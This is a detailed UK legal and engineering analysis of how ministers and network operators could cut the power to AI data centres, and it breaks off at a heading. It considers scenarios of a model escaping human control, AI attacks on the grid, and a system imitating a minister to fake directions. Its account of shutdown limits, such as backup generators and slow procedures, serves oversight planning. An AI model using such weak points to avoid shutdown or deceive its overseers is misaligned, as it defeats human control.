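In this scenario, a company is training a model, nothing has gone wrong yet, and ministers believe the finished system might escape human control. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the government told peers that it was preparing for the possibility of rapid AI progress with "transformative impacts on society and national security". That statement would help show that ministers hadn't invented the concern, but it isn't evidence about any particular training run or about electricity.

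Section 96 covers emergencies that "may occur", so an attack doesn't have to be under way. But the minister has to combine two uncertain predictions. If advisers thought there was a 10% chance that the run would produce an uncontrollable system, and a 50% chance that such a system would disrupt electricity supplies, the combined chance would be 5%.

It is unclear whether a 5% chance is enough. A 5% chance isn't "likely" in ordinary English, but in *In re H* (1996), a child protection case, the House of Lords read "likely" as a real possibility that can't sensibly be ignored, given the gravity of the feared harm. The wording of section 96, "may be likely", is looser still. A minister who feared a nationwide blackout lasting weeks could reasonably argue that a 5% chance met the test. The argument would be much weaker if the 5% were a guess that nobody could explain.

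The third premise is also a problem, because stopping the run would prevent the emergency, and preventing something is arguably different from mitigating its effects. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations for "preventing, controlling or mitigating" an aspect or effect of an emergency, which suggests that the three words mean different things. On that view, section 96 would let the minister prepare for a future emergency, for example by ordering network operators to stock spare transformers, but not remove its cause.

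The minister could reply that the surest way to mitigate an emergency's effects is to prevent them. The emergency code gives this argument some support, because in it the UK Government accepts that early action might solve a looming problem. A court could accept or reject the argument, and would probably be more sympathetic if the danger were close.

The minister's purpose also matters. People who fear uncontrollable AI mostly worry about people losing control of the future or dying, rather than about power cuts. These fears are a proper reason for a direction if section 96 allows the minister to mitigate all the effects of a qualifying emergency. If only the effects on electricity count, the minister's real reason is outside the Act.

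A minister relying on a general worry about advanced AI would therefore probably lose. The minister would have a better chance with specific evidence, such as test results showing that an early version of the model had repeatedly tried to break into network operators' systems.

The claimant's lawyers would also cite the government's public statements. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, reports that the Cabinet Office said in September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The government would find this embarrassing to explain to a judge, but it has little legal weight, because a remark in 2026 can't change what Parliament meant in 1989, and the Cabinet Office may have been making a practical point.

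### Data centres cause a shortage

In the fourth case, the AI is behaving normally, but its electricity use is the problem. If demand is about to exceed supply, the minister can reasonably think that supplies may be disrupted, and cutting demand would directly mitigate the shortage. The government already plans for a similar use of section 96.

The shortage has to be an emergency. A forecast that data centres will outgrow the grid in five years is a planning problem, because the government has time to build power stations or refuse connections. A direction is also unlikely in a sudden early-evening shortfall, which, according to the UK Government's code, NESO and the network operators would handle under their existing industry rules. Section 96 is more useful when a shortage will last for days or weeks.

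The minister would find it harder to justify singling out a data centre, because the code aims to spread power cuts evenly and courts expect ministers to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. The data centre's size could be a good reason. Disconnecting one that draws 500 MW would save about as much electricity as cutting off 500,000 homes using 1 kW each. Many people would think it fairer to pause some computing than to cut power to that many homes.

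It would be less defensible to choose an AI company's site over a similar one running online shops because the minister disliked what the AI company was doing. A minister could use a shortage as an excuse to stop a training run, but the case against Braintree council suggests that a court would examine the real reason for the decision.

### Property rights and proportionality

A direction that satisfies section 96 can still be unlawful under the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires ministers to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. These include the right to "the peaceful enjoyment" of possessions, which protects companies as well as people. The possessions here would include the building, its chips and probably existing contracts.

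Cutting the power leaves the owner with all their property, so a court would probably treat it as controlling the use of property rather than confiscating it. The state can control the use of property if it acts lawfully, in the general interest and proportionately. A direction outside section 96 would not meet the lawfulness requirement, even if it was sensible.

In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court set out four questions for judging proportionality. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim? And does the measure strike a fair balance between the person's rights and the community's interests?

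Protecting the country from a blackout would easily satisfy the first question. A direction would be most vulnerable on the third. If the company had offered to stop the training run and let inspectors check, the minister would need a good reason for cutting the power anyway. In a shortage, an order to halve the site's demand might be enough. A direction that also shut down the servers of another tenant, such as a hospital, would be much harder to justify than one affecting a single AI company.

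A lack of compensation wouldn't necessarily make the direction unlawful, since states often control how people use property without paying them. But it would count against a cut that lasted for months. The minister would be wise to put an end date in the direction or promise regular reviews.

*Bank Mellat* also shows the risk of singling out one company. The Treasury had barred an Iranian bank from Britain's financial sector because of concerns about nuclear proliferation. Although courts show deference on national security, a majority of the court held that the ban was unlawful, partly because the Treasury hadn't justified treating the bank differently from other Iranian banks that posed similar risks. A minister who disconnected one AI company's data centre while its rivals did equally dangerous training nearby would face the same objection.

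### Whether a court could act before the power went off

The data centre's owner could ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful. It could also ask for an urgent order suspending the direction until a full hearing. The High Court in England and Wales has a judge on duty at night and at weekends. In Scotland, the owner would go to the Court of Session. *M v Home Office* established in 1993 that the English courts can grant injunctions, including temporary ones, against ministers.

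The owner would first have to know about the direction. Section 96 gives it no right to a warning, but the common law might. In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court also held that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond, even though the Act in that case didn't require it. A minister can skip this step if there isn't time or if a warning would defeat the purpose. Both exceptions could apply during an attack on the grid, but they would be less convincing for a training run that had worried officials for three months, unless officials feared that the company would copy the model abroad.

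If the owner did reach a judge in time, the judge would ask whether there was a serious legal question and then which mistake would do more harm. Wrongly blocking the cut might lead to a national blackout or worse, while wrongly allowing it would lose the company money and time, though engineers could normally resume training from the last save. A judge with an hour to decide would probably let the cut go ahead and arrange a full hearing within days, particularly if the grid was already under attack.

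If the government fears a training run, the judge has more options, because the company could promise the court that it would pause the run until the hearing. That would give the government most of what it wanted without a power cut, and breaking the promise would be contempt of court. The minister might object that nobody could check whether the run had stopped, so the company would do well to offer inspectors access.

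Some of the government's evidence might be secret. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets courts hear sensitive national security evidence without the claimant present, while a security-cleared lawyer represents the claimant's interests. This would make it harder for the data centre's owner to challenge the technical case for cutting the power, for example by showing that investigators had traced the attack to the wrong building.

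If the court eventually found the direction unlawful, it could quash the direction, and the network operator could reconnect the site. Since 2022, courts in England and Wales have also been able to delay the effect of a quashing order, which could keep the power off while ministers looked for another legal basis.

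## Wider powers over fuel and electricity use

A minister would struggle to apply section 96 to a data centre that generates its own power, or to an emergency that has little to do with electricity. Other energy powers deal with the first problem fairly well but do little about the second.

### Ordering a power station to stop

Section 34 of the *Electricity Act 1989* lets the Secretary of State tell a power station's operator how much fuel to keep and when to use it. A direction can also require the operator "to operate, or not to operate" the station for set periods, at set levels of output or on set fuels. The section covers stations of at least 10 MW (the Act says 50 MW, but an order lowered the threshold in 1990) that run on fuel other than waste or manufactured gases. This includes gas, coal, diesel and nuclear plants, but probably not batteries, wind farms or solar farms, which use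 no fuel.

Section 34 has no emergency test and imposes no duty to consult the operator. It also applies to operators without a licence, as the UK Government's *Fuel Security Code* confirms. It clearly covers the AI company that owns a 300 MW gas plant and uses all the power itself, though it's doubtful whether section 96 does. Section 34 may also cover a large bank of backup diesel generators, if a court accepts that they make up a "generating station".

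Section 34 would also be easier for the minister to enforce. Under section 35 of the Electricity Act 1989, disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and a company convicted on indictment faces an unlimited fine. Section 35 applies inspection powers from the Energy Act 1976, so officials could visit the plant to check that it had stopped and, with a warrant, enter by force.

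However, stopping an ordinary power station wouldn't cut off a particular data centre. Power stations feed a shared network, so if the minister stopped a 500 MW gas plant, NESO would get the 500 MW from other generators. Even a data centre with a contract to buy that plant's output would keep drawing power from the grid while its supplier bought replacement electricity. The minister would have to stop enough stations to cause a shortage, which would also affect homes and hospitals.

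A section 34 direction could shut down a data centre that is wired directly to a power plant and has no grid connection, once any batteries ran out. If the site had a grid connection, the minister would also need to direct the network operator under section 96, or the site could switch to grid power.

The minister would still have to use section 34 for a proper purpose. The section is about fuel stocks and running power stations, and it is in Part I of the Act, under which ministers must protect the interests of electricity consumers. Part I also mentions protecting the public, but only from "dangers arising from the generation, transmission, distribution or supply of electricity". An AI model that runs on the electricity isn't that kind of danger. If the model was attacking the grid, the minister could argue that stopping the power station that supplied it protected consumers' supplies.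 Without such an attack, a court would probably think the minister was misusing the section.

### Directions to NESO and the transmission companies

While a direction about how a station runs or uses its fuel is in force, the minister can also use section 35 to direct NESO and the transmission companies to carry on their licensed activities in a particular way or to achieve particular objectives.

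A court would almost certainly object if a minister gave a fuel direction just to be able to use section 35 to get around section 96. The minister could order an unrelated power station to stop for an hour, which needs no emergency, and then tell National Grid to run its network so that no power reached a named data centre. The wording might just allow this for a site connected directly to the transmission network, but Parliament described section 35 as "supplementary to section 34". Section 35 also doesn't let the minister direct distribution network operators.

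### The Fuel Security Code

The code explains how the electricity industry should carry out these directions. When the minister orders a station to run or not to run, a "security period" begins. Distribution companies must then operate their networks consistently with the transmission system, and the code takes priority over the Grid Code and the market's trading rules. To end the period, the minister must consult Ofgem and notify every licence holder of the end date.

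The code doesn't require the station to be important to the grid. An order to stop one AI company's gas plant would therefore seem to put the whole industry into a security period, which would be cumbersome and would make the order hard to keep secret.

Under the code, a licensed generator can claim compensation, paid by electricity suppliers, for exceptional costs that a direction causes. Because the code works through licences, an AI company generating under an exemption would have to obey the direction but could not use this scheme.

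Ministers have used section 34 for its more ordinary purpose, which is to give directions on fuel stocks. According to the code, standing directions took effect on 31 March 1990.

### Restricting what a data centre uses

The *Energy Act 1976* is more useful against a data centre because it lets the minister restrict how businesses use electricity. Under section 1, the minister can make orders to regulate or prohibit the production, supply, acquisition or use of electricity and fuel. An order can apply to everyone, to a class of businesses or to named premises.

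Section 2 lets the minister issue a direction prohibiting an individual business from using electricity "for specified purposes or during specified periods". On its face, this wording would let the minister forbid a company to use electricity to train a particular model while the rest of the building kept running. In a co-location data centre, the minister could give the direction to the AI company renting the space, and a bank's servers in the next hall would stay on.

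The direction could also apply regardless of where the electricity came from or whether anyone involved had a licence. It could cover power from the company's own generators, and a separate order could stop the site from buying diesel for them. Unlike section 96, these powers extend to Northern Ireland.

The drawback of a direction under the 1976 Act is that it relies on the company to switch off its own machines, whereas a network operator can cut the power without the company's help. The company might refuse, or it might have lost control of the AI system and be unable to comply.

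The Act gives companies good reasons to obey a section 2 direction. Breaching one can lead to up to two years in prison, and managers can be personally liable if they agreed to the breach or caused it through neglect. Officials can inspect the site and demand documents, but they would need technical experts with them to tell whether the chips were still training the model.

The UK Government's emergency code describes a blunter restriction, an order requiring businesses to cut their consumption by a certain percentage. Suppliers might have to identify sites using more than a certain amount, so that officials could check compliance. This would work well in a shortage but badly against a dangerous model, because a company told to halve its electricity use could shut down its other work and keep the training run going.

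### The Order in Council

To use the 1976 Act in full, ministers need an Order in Council, a formal order that the King makes on their advice. Without one, they can't give section 2 directions at all.

There are two grounds for making the order. One is that the UK has to meet its obligations to the International Energy Agency when fuel supplies fall or are at risk. The other is an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies.

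Ministers must lay the order before Parliament after the King makes it. An order made on the emergency ground lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. Those 28 days don't include time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when the Commons is away for more than four days, so an order made at the start of the summer recess could stay in force for much longer without a vote. Once approved, the order can last for 12 months, and both Houses can renew it for a year at a time.

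Once the order is in force, the minister can give section 2 directions without another vote. The Act doesn't require the minister to consult the company first, although it does for directions about oil stocks. Either House can annul orders made under section 1.

An Order in Council also allows the minister, under section 4, to authorise people who supply or use electricity to disregard their contractual and statutory obligations. Section 96 does not deal with contracts. With this authorisation, a supplier could stop supplying a data centre without breaking its contract, and a cloud company could be excused from a promise to use electricity on a customer's behalf.

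It's less certain that section 4 would protect a network operator. In 1976, the state-owned area boards in England and Wales ran the local wires and sold electricity, so Parliament had little reason to distinguish between the two activities. A company that now only runs the wires may not be "supplying" electricity. However, the emergency code assumes that ministers could direct network operators under the 1976 Act, for example to carry out rota disconnections.

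### Whether AI would meet the 1976 test

The emergency ground is slightly broader than section 96 in some ways. It covers fuel as well as electricity, so an AI attack on oil refineries could qualify even if the electricity supply continued. The emergency also only has to "affect" supplies, which is arguably a looser test than disrupting them.

In other ways the test is stricter. The emergency must exist or be imminent, whereas section 96 covers one that "may occur". The emergency must also make it necessary for the government to have exceptional powers over "the sources and availability of energy". "Necessary" is a higher standard than section 96's "requisite or expedient", although in practice ministers judge whether it is met, because the King acts on their advice.

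An AI attack on the grid would probably meet the test, although ministers would have to explain why section 96 wasn't enough. One good explanation would be that the data centre had its own generators. An attack confined to hospitals or banks would not meet the test, or the one in section 96, because it would have no link to energy supplies.

The 1976 Act is less suited than section 96 to dealing with a training run that ministers fear. If advisers thought there was a 5% chance that the run would eventually lead to a blackout, ministers would find it very hard to call the emergency imminent. The case for using the Act is strongest in an ordinary shortage, whether or not data centres caused it.

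For example, if a cold winter and a loss of gas imports led to an Order in Council, the minister could probably ban large AI training runs while the order was in force to save electricity for homes, since training can usually be postponed. As under section 96, though, saving electricity would have to be the real reason for the ban.

### Orders to conserve energy

One part of the 1976 Act lets the minister restrict electricity use without an emergency or an Order in Council if this seems "desirable for the purpose of conserving energy". The minister must first consult organisations representing the people affected, including energy consumers and suppliers.

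A large training run uses a lot of energy. One that drew 100 MW for 90 days would use 216,000 megawatt-hours. A minister could therefore reasonably argue for an order restricting such runs to save electricity, and could apply the order to named premises.

The argument would fail if the order banned training but let the company use the same electricity for other work. Such an order would save no energy, and a judge would quickly suspect that it had another purpose. To look like a real conservation measure, the order would have to reduce the site's total consumption, and the minister would have to explain why other heavy users could carry on.

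These orders are also weaker than the emergency powers. The penalty is only a fine, and officials can't enter premises just to enforce the order. The minister also can't use these orders to stop the site from buying diesel, because they cover only use.

### The three-day week

The UK Government has restricted commercial electricity use nationwide before. In late 1973, the miners' union banned overtime in a pay dispute, aiming to halve coal production. Most of Britain's electricity came from coal, and Fortune (2021) notes that oil prices rose by 300% that year.

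On 13 December, Prime Minister Edward Heath announced restrictions under the *Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973*. The main one, according to a Surf Wiki article, was the Electricity (Industrial and Commercial Use) (Control) (No. 2) Order 1973. From the start of January 1974, it limited commercial electricity use to three consecutive days a week.

The restriction soon caused complaints about who had to work at weekends. On 22 January, MPs asked for the working days to rotate, while ministers reviewed whether to ease the limits (Hansard, 1974). After Heath's government fell, the new Energy Secretary, Eric Varley, ended the three-day week on 7 March, according to All Our Yesterdays' *December 13, 1973* (2023).

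The 1976 Act replaced most of the 1973 Act, and ministers could impose a similar limit today. A three-day week would slow an AI training run without ending it. A run that needed 90 days of computing would take about 210 days if engineers could save its progress and restart it each week without losing time.

Heath's government restricted businesses to save coal. That precedent supports restricting businesses during an energy shortage, but it offers much less support for restricting one business because of what it does with the electricity.

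### The Civil Contingencies Act

The general fallback is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Human welfare includes health services, communications and the supply of money, so an AI attack on hospitals or banks could qualify without any link to electricity. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, the need for regulations must be urgent, and existing laws must be too slow or such that they might not be effective enough. Regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The Act would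 still be hard to use against a training run that ministers feared was dangerous, because they would have to show that an emergency was about to happen.

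## How network operators would cut the supply

To carry out a direction to cut off a data centre, someone would have to open a circuit breaker, a switch built to interrupt very large currents. That person would usually work in a network operator's control room. The only published plan for using section 96 to cut customers off is ESEC, the UK Government's emergency code for long shortages. There seems to be no published procedure for disconnecting one named site.

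### From the minister's decision to the switch

Under ESEC, an industry emergency team, which includes the energy department, Ofgem, NESO and the network operators, first presents the evidence that rota disconnections are necessary. It has to explain why milder measures haven't worked or may not be enough, and confirm that the network operators are ready. A separate team in the energy department briefs ministers. The Energy Secretary then sets the size and length of the cuts in a direction to the network operators.

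Network operators must be able to start a rota within 24 hours of the minister's decision. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code 2014* allowed them 48 hours. Under that edition, the minister would seek emergency powers under the Energy Act 1976 before ordering a rota. The current edition puts section 96 first and keeps the 1976 Act for cases that need wider powers, so officials now seem to prefer the quicker power.

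Once the rota is running, each day follows a timetable:

- By 14:00, NESO advises the energy department how many groups of customers need to lose power at a time over the 24 hours starting at 00:30.
- By 15:00, the department confirms an outline plan, which the public can see.
- By 17:30, after reducing the cuts as far as it can, NESO sends each network operator an activation schedule with exact times for disconnecting and reconnecting each group.
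- From 00:30, the control rooms switch the groups off and on.

Network operators stagger the switching so that demand doesn't jump or fall too sharply. A changeover can take an hour in the worst case, when nine groups go off while nine others come back. The operators report to the department at least once a day, and NESO can change the plan at any time. As supplies recover, the minister may give further directions, and the department then tells the industry when the emergency is over.

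This timetable suits a shortage that NESO can forecast a day ahead, but it would be far too slow for an AI attack already under way.

### A faster process that needs no minister

NESO can also order rotating power cuts without a direction or emergency powers, because the Demand Control Rotation Protocol is part of the industry's own rules. Ofgem (2026) approved the protocol on 30 July, and it became part of the Grid Code on 13 August. Ofgem's *Distribution Code DCRP MP 25 06 Authority decision* (2026) covers the matching changes for local networks.

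NESO needs at least eight hours' warning of a shortage. According to its *Final Modification Report GC0176* (2026), NESO sends the network operators one notice to get ready, one to start and one to stop. The operators have eight hours to prepare the first eight groups of customers and 24 hours to prepare all 14 groups in the rota, or longer if those times aren't practicable. They spend most of this time rearranging the network so that each group can lose power without affecting protected customers.

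Network operators can also disconnect four more groups, called Fast Load Blocks, with little or no notice and without rearranging them first, which cuts demand by up to 20%. If the grid's frequency still falls too far, equipment disconnects customers automatically. Ofgem notes that some of these customers may already be off because of the rota, which would weaken this last defence. The energy department's review of shortage planning still has to deal with that problem.

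The protocol wouldn't help a minister stop one data centre, because it is for shortages and NESO's instructions under it apply to whole groups of customers. It also leaves out customers connected directly to the transmission network, although the working group that drafted it didn't rule out including them later. The largest AI data centres could therefore keep their full supply in the first hours of a shortage while nearby homes lost theirs.

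NESO has other ways to reduce demand at those sites. Under National Grid ESO's *Operating Code No. 6 (OC6)* (2023), an earlier version of the Grid Code's rules on cutting demand, the system operator itself handled directly connected customers. An ESEC rota also includes these customers.

### What a rota would do to a data centre

ESEC divides the customers on each distribution network into 18 load blocks, each with about 5% of the network's demand. Together they cover 90% of demand, and the other 10% is for Protected Sites, which keep their supply. Each block has a letter from A to U, leaving out F, I and O, and the letter appears on customers' bills.

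The level of a rota is the number of blocks that are off at any time. A day has eight three-hour periods, so at level n the network operator makes 8n disconnections a day and shares them among 18 blocks. The average time off for each block is:

8n × 3 hours ÷ 18 = 4n/3 hours a day

For a data centre that draws a constant 100 MW and has no other source of power, this gives:

| Level | Share of network demand cut | Average time off per day | Energy the site loses per day |
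|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 hour 20 minutes | 133 MWh |
| 3 | 15% | 4 hours | 400 MWh |
| 9 | 45% | 12 hours | 1,200 MWh |
| 18 | 90% | 24 hours | 2,400 MWh |

At level 3, the site would lose a sixth of its electricity. A training run that needed 90 days of computing would take about 108 days, plus whatever time engineers lost restarting it after each cut. If the site switched to its own generators, the run might not slow down.

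The cuts would fall unevenly through the week. In the UK Government's default rota for continuous shortages, block A at level 3 loses power for three periods on Monday, one on Tuesday, three on Wednesday and one early on Sunday. That comes to 24 hours, slightly less than the average of 28. A data centre in block A would have 78 hours of uninterrupted power between Wednesday evening and the early hours of Sunday.

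For shortages that last only a few hours, such as an evening peak, ESEC has a simpler rota that cuts blocks in alphabetical order, with each event starting where the last one stopped. If NESO needed to cut three blocks for one three-hour period each evening, a data centre would lose power once every six days.

Both rotas spread the cuts as equally as possible, so they are a poor way to cut off one site. To keep a data centre off all day, the minister would have to go to level 18, which would black out every unprotected customer on the network.

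The minister could depart from the rota and keep only the data centre's block off, but other customers in that block would lose power too. If Britain's 14 distribution areas were the same size, a block in each would be about 160 MW at peak demand. Keeping one off to stop a 100 MW data centre would also cut off 60 MW of other demand, equivalent to about 60,000 homes using 1 kW each.

### Which data centres keep their supply

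Some data centres could avoid the rota by becoming Protected Sites. A Protected Site normally has to provide a service on the UK Government's approved list, which has four tiers. The top tier covers energy infrastructure, and the next covers major hospitals. The third includes "data centres which are vital to the operation of Essential Services", alongside services such as ambulance control rooms and drinking water. The last covers industrial sites, such as steelworks, that repeated power cuts would badly damage.

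A data centre also needs a letter of support from the government department responsible. ESEC names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the prime minister split up that department three months after the code came out, so a data centre applying today would first have to find out which department is now responsible.

The site must then show either that it has no standby generation (backup generators that can keep its important work going) and can't install any, or that it can't keep providing the essential service on standby generation alone. Most large data centres have backup generators, so they would have to show the second. An AI company's training site would probably fail at an earlier stage, because training a model isn't an essential service.

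Finally, the network operator must be able to keep the site on without also supplying too many other customers. The site meets this requirement if it has a discrete feeder (a high-voltage circuit that serves it alone) or if only a marginal amount of unprotected demand shares its circuit. The energy department can make exceptions in writing.

A co-location data centre that hosts both a hospital's records and an AI company could qualify as a Protected Site because of the hospital. But during a rota, a Protected Site must reduce its consumption to what its critical function needs, as far as is reasonably practicable. On a fair reading, the data centre's operator should shut down the AI company's servers and keep the hospital's running. Officials can ask for records of the site's consumption, though these might not show which servers were on. A site of national or regional importance that can't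 reduce its consumption can agree an exemption in advance.

An unprotected data centre might also keep its supply because of where it is connected. If it shares a circuit with a hospital, the network operator may be unable to cut off one without the other. Operators can also leave the power on in an area where small generators are sending a lot of power to the grid.

Protected status wouldn't prevent a minister from disconnecting a site for another reason, because the list applies only during a shortage and can't by itself block a section 96 direction. The status would still be useful in an AI emergency as a warning that people depend on something in the building.

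### Disconnecting one named site

A minister who wanted to stop a particular data centre would do better to direct the network operator to cut off only that site. This use of section 96 seems to be untested, but the engineering is mostly routine because network operators often isolate single customers for maintenance or safety.

The direction would need careful wording because, to engineers, de-energising a site means opening the switches that feed it, while disconnecting it can mean removing the connection altogether. Under NESO's *CUSC* (2024), the contract rules for using the transmission network, at least six months normally pass between de-energising a defaulting customer's site and disconnecting it. A minister who wanted the power off immediately should direct the operator to de-energise the site, list every circuit that feeds it and state who can authorise turning it back on.

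A site with its own feeder is the easiest to cut off. An engineer in the control room can usually open the breakers remotely, and nobody outside the site loses power. Large data centres tend to have at least two circuits in case one fails, so the engineer has to open the breakers on all of them. The switching itself should take minutes.

Checking that the direction is genuine could take longer. An AI system that could attack the grid might also be able to imitate a minister's voice or send a convincing email, so control room staff would want to call the department back on a number they already had.

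ESEC encourages customers who want their sites protected to pay for a discrete feeder, because the network operator can then keep the site on while it turns off the neighbours. The same feeder also makes it easy to turn off the site and keep the neighbours on.

A smaller data centre may share its circuit with offices, shops or homes. Opening the breaker at the substation would be quick, but it would cut off those customers too. The network operator could instead send engineers to open the switch where the supply enters the data centre. That would probably take an hour or more, depending on how far away they were and whether the owner let them in.

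The operator might also be able to supply the neighbours through a different circuit. The rotation protocol allows eight hours for preparing load blocks, which suggests that rearranging a network can be slow, although isolating one site should be much simpler than preparing eight blocks. If a hospital were on the circuit, most ministers would wait for the engineers unless the danger was extreme.

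The cable into the building may also belong to an independent distribution network operator, a licensed company that runs a small network, often connected to one of the 14 main ones. NESO's working group discussed delays when a main operator has to pass a disconnection instruction on to an independent one, and concluded that these arrangements needed a separate review. To act faster, a minister could direct the main operator to disconnect the whole small network, but all of its customers would lose power.

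The largest AI data centres are likely to be connected directly to the transmission network. *Data Centre Impact Study* (Lonsdale-Smith and Moses-Gair, 2025) found that developers of sites of 250 MW or more have generally not applied for distribution connections. It also reports that NESO's modelling has assumed that about 40% of data centre capacity will connect to distribution networks, which leaves about 60% for transmission.

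Under NESO's *Grid Code* (2026), the control room instructs a directly connected customer through an engineer responsible for the customer's site. If the data centre isn't willing to switch itself off, the transmission company has to open the breakers at its own substation. The minister would be wise to direct both NESO and the transmission company, so that neither has to wait for the other to decide whether it may act.

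If both companies were prepared, cutting the supply could also take minutes. Other customers would usually be unaffected, because the site has its own connection at the substation. If several data centres used the same substation, as National Grid plans at Dorman Point, the company would have to open only the right breakers.

A process already exists for cutting off one directly connected customer, though its purpose is commercial. Ofgem's *Connection and Use of System Code (CUSC) CMP254* (2016) approved rules that let a supplier instruct the system operator to de-energise a customer, for example over unpaid bills. The system operator then instructs the transmission company.

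This process is deliberately slow. According to National Grid, which ran the system at the time, the version Ofgem chose adds a delay of up to about a week to identify any other customers who get their power through the site and discuss alternatives with them. Some companies objected because the supplier takes on more risk during the delay. An AI emergency would not allow a week's wait, but the minister would still have to find out who else was on the site's private wires. It would make sense to collect that information for the largest data centres now.

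These timings apply only if the network's remote controls are working. If an AI system had broken into them, or if operators had shut them down as a precaution, staff would have to drive to the substations and open the breakers by hand. If several sites had to be cut off at once, the time needed could depend on how many qualified engineers were on duty.

### What connection agreements permit

Section 96 doesn't override contracts, so a network operator's lawyers would want to know whether its agreement with the data centre allows the cut.

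National Grid's *Draft HV BCA*, a draft connection agreement for sites on a high-voltage distribution network, lists situations in which the network operator can instruct the customer to de-energise immediately, or can reduce the power the customer may import to zero. The customer pays the cost of following the instruction. Section 3 of the Energy Networks Association's *National Terms of Connection* usually applies to large industrial and commercial properties, so lawyers would need to check that too.

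CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) points out that connection terms vary widely across the industry. One data centre's agreement might clearly allow the network operator to cut the supply on the government's orders, while another's might leave the network operator arguing that it had no choice.

Directly connected sites have more uniform terms. Under the CUSC, NESO can de-energise a customer's equipment without a direction from a minister if it reasonably thinks that the condition or operation of the grid, or of the customer's electrical system, poses an immediate threat of injury or serious damage.

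That power would cover some AI emergencies. Suppose an AI system took control of a 500 MW data centre's power equipment and switched the load on and off to destabilise the grid. The way the site's electrical system was operating would threaten the grid, so NESO could cut the site off immediately. If the AI system instead attacked a bank over the internet, the site's electrical system would be working normally, so the power probably wouldn't apply. NESO must restore the supply as soon as practicable once the reason for cutting it has gone.

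The CUSC's other grounds for de-energising a customer are mostly unpaid bills and broken rules. For these, NESO usually has to give at least 48 hours' notice, often after allowing 28 days to fix the problem. The notice period falls to 12 hours if the customer's breach seriously threatens to put NESO or a transmission company in breach of its own licence.

If the minister directed NESO under the national security condition in its licence, NESO would largely avoid the contract problem. While NESO obeys such a direction, the CUSC suspends its conflicting obligations to customers and NESO isn't liable for failing to meet them. NESO needs the minister's agreement before giving customers the details. The suspension clause doesn't mention section 96, so for a section 96 direction NESO would probably rely on the CUSC's general clause on events that make it unable to perform its obligations.

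It would be simpler to settle the matter when a data centre first connects. Under Electricity North West's *Managed Connection Agreement*, customers let the company control their supply without notice, as part of a scheme to free up spare capacity on its network. A network operator could put a similar clause in its agreements with new AI data centres and make a ministerial direction one of the triggers. The agreement could also identify the switches, the other customers affected and the person to call.

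### What happens to the grid

When a large data centre suddenly stops drawing power, the surplus pushes the grid's frequency up. How fast it rises depends on how much energy the heavy spinning machines connected to the grid are storing, because they have to speed up to absorb the surplus. As an approximation:

rise in hertz per second = 50 × lost load ÷ (2 × stored energy)

Suppose the machines store 120,000 megawatt-seconds, which is plausible for a night when few large power stations are running. Losing a 100 MW data centre would raise the frequency by about 0.02 hertz per second, which the control room could easily handle. Losing 500 MW would raise it by about 0.1 hertz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would pass the normal legal limit of 50.5 hertz in about five seconds, or in less than two seconds if the loss were 1,440 MW, roughly the initial capacity planned at Dorman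 Point.

Batteries and generators start to respond within a second or so, and NESO already prepares for sudden losses of demand, such as the failure of an undersea cable that is exporting power. Cutting off one 500 MW site should therefore be manageable on a normal day. Under a rota, one load block across all of Britain's networks would be much larger, at about 2,250 MW when demand peaks at 45 GW, although operators would stagger the switching.

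The risk is greater if the grid is already unstable, which it might be if AI were attacking it. Even a few minutes' warning would let NESO reduce generation in step with the cut and have batteries ready to absorb surplus power. Ideally the data centre would lower its own demand first. Opening its circuits one at a time might not lower demand gradually, because many sites automatically move their load to the remaining circuits. The whole load could then drop all at once when the last breaker opened.

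AI training sites already cause sudden changes of this kind. Lonsdale-Smith and Moses-Gair reproduce an example from North American data in which a site's demand moves very quickly between about 60% of its rated level during training and about 17% while it saves its progress. At a 500 MW site, that would be a drop of about 215 MW in normal operation. NESO would need to know what the site was drawing just before the cut, since the figure in the site's connection agreement could be much too high.

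Several data centres can also disconnect from the grid at the same time without anyone ordering it. When a fault makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, their equipment may switch them all to backup power. In Northern Ireland, where section 96 doesn't apply, the system operator, SONI, wants large customers to stay connected through brief faults, and its *Large Demand Customers* (2026) cites harmful effects on the grid in recent years. If an attack on the British grid caused faults near a cluster of data centres, NESO could lose much of their demand just as it was preparing to cut off one of them.

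Turning a site back on causes the opposite problem, so NESO would want it to restart in stages, with enough spare generation running to supply it.

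## What happens at a data centre when the grid supply stops

When a network operator opens the breakers that feed a data centre, the computers inside normally keep running, because companies build these sites to withstand power cuts. The equipment that protects a hospital's records during a grid fault would also keep a dangerous AI model running after a ministerial direction to cut the supply. A site with full diesel tanks could easily run for a day or two.

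### The first seconds and minutes

Losing one grid circuit may have no effect on a data centre. Amazon's campus at Didcot in Oxfordshire is designed with two independent circuits, either of which can power the whole site, according to the Environment Agency's *Permitting Decisions- Bespoke Permit* (2026).

If every circuit loses power, batteries take over almost instantly. SLR Consulting's *Best Available Techniques and Operating Techniques* (2026), part of a permit application for a data centre at Avonmouth near Bristol, describes how the batteries power the servers while the building's control system detects the loss and automatically starts the diesel generators. Data centre batteries typically last a few minutes, and a standby diesel generator usually needs less than one minute to start.

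Avonmouth will have 32 generators of 2.424 MW each, including one spare. The control system runs only as many as the servers and cooling need, and if one fails, the others share its load. If several failed at once, the operator would have to turn some servers off.

Cooling can also fail in the first few minutes. Batteries often support the servers but not the large chillers, so the hall warms up until the generators are running. Halls full of AI chips warm up faster because they produce more heat in the same space. Lonsdale-Smith and Moses-Gair give a range of 50 to 120 kW for a rack of AI servers and 30 to 85 kW for a rack of cloud servers.

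### How long the fuel lasts

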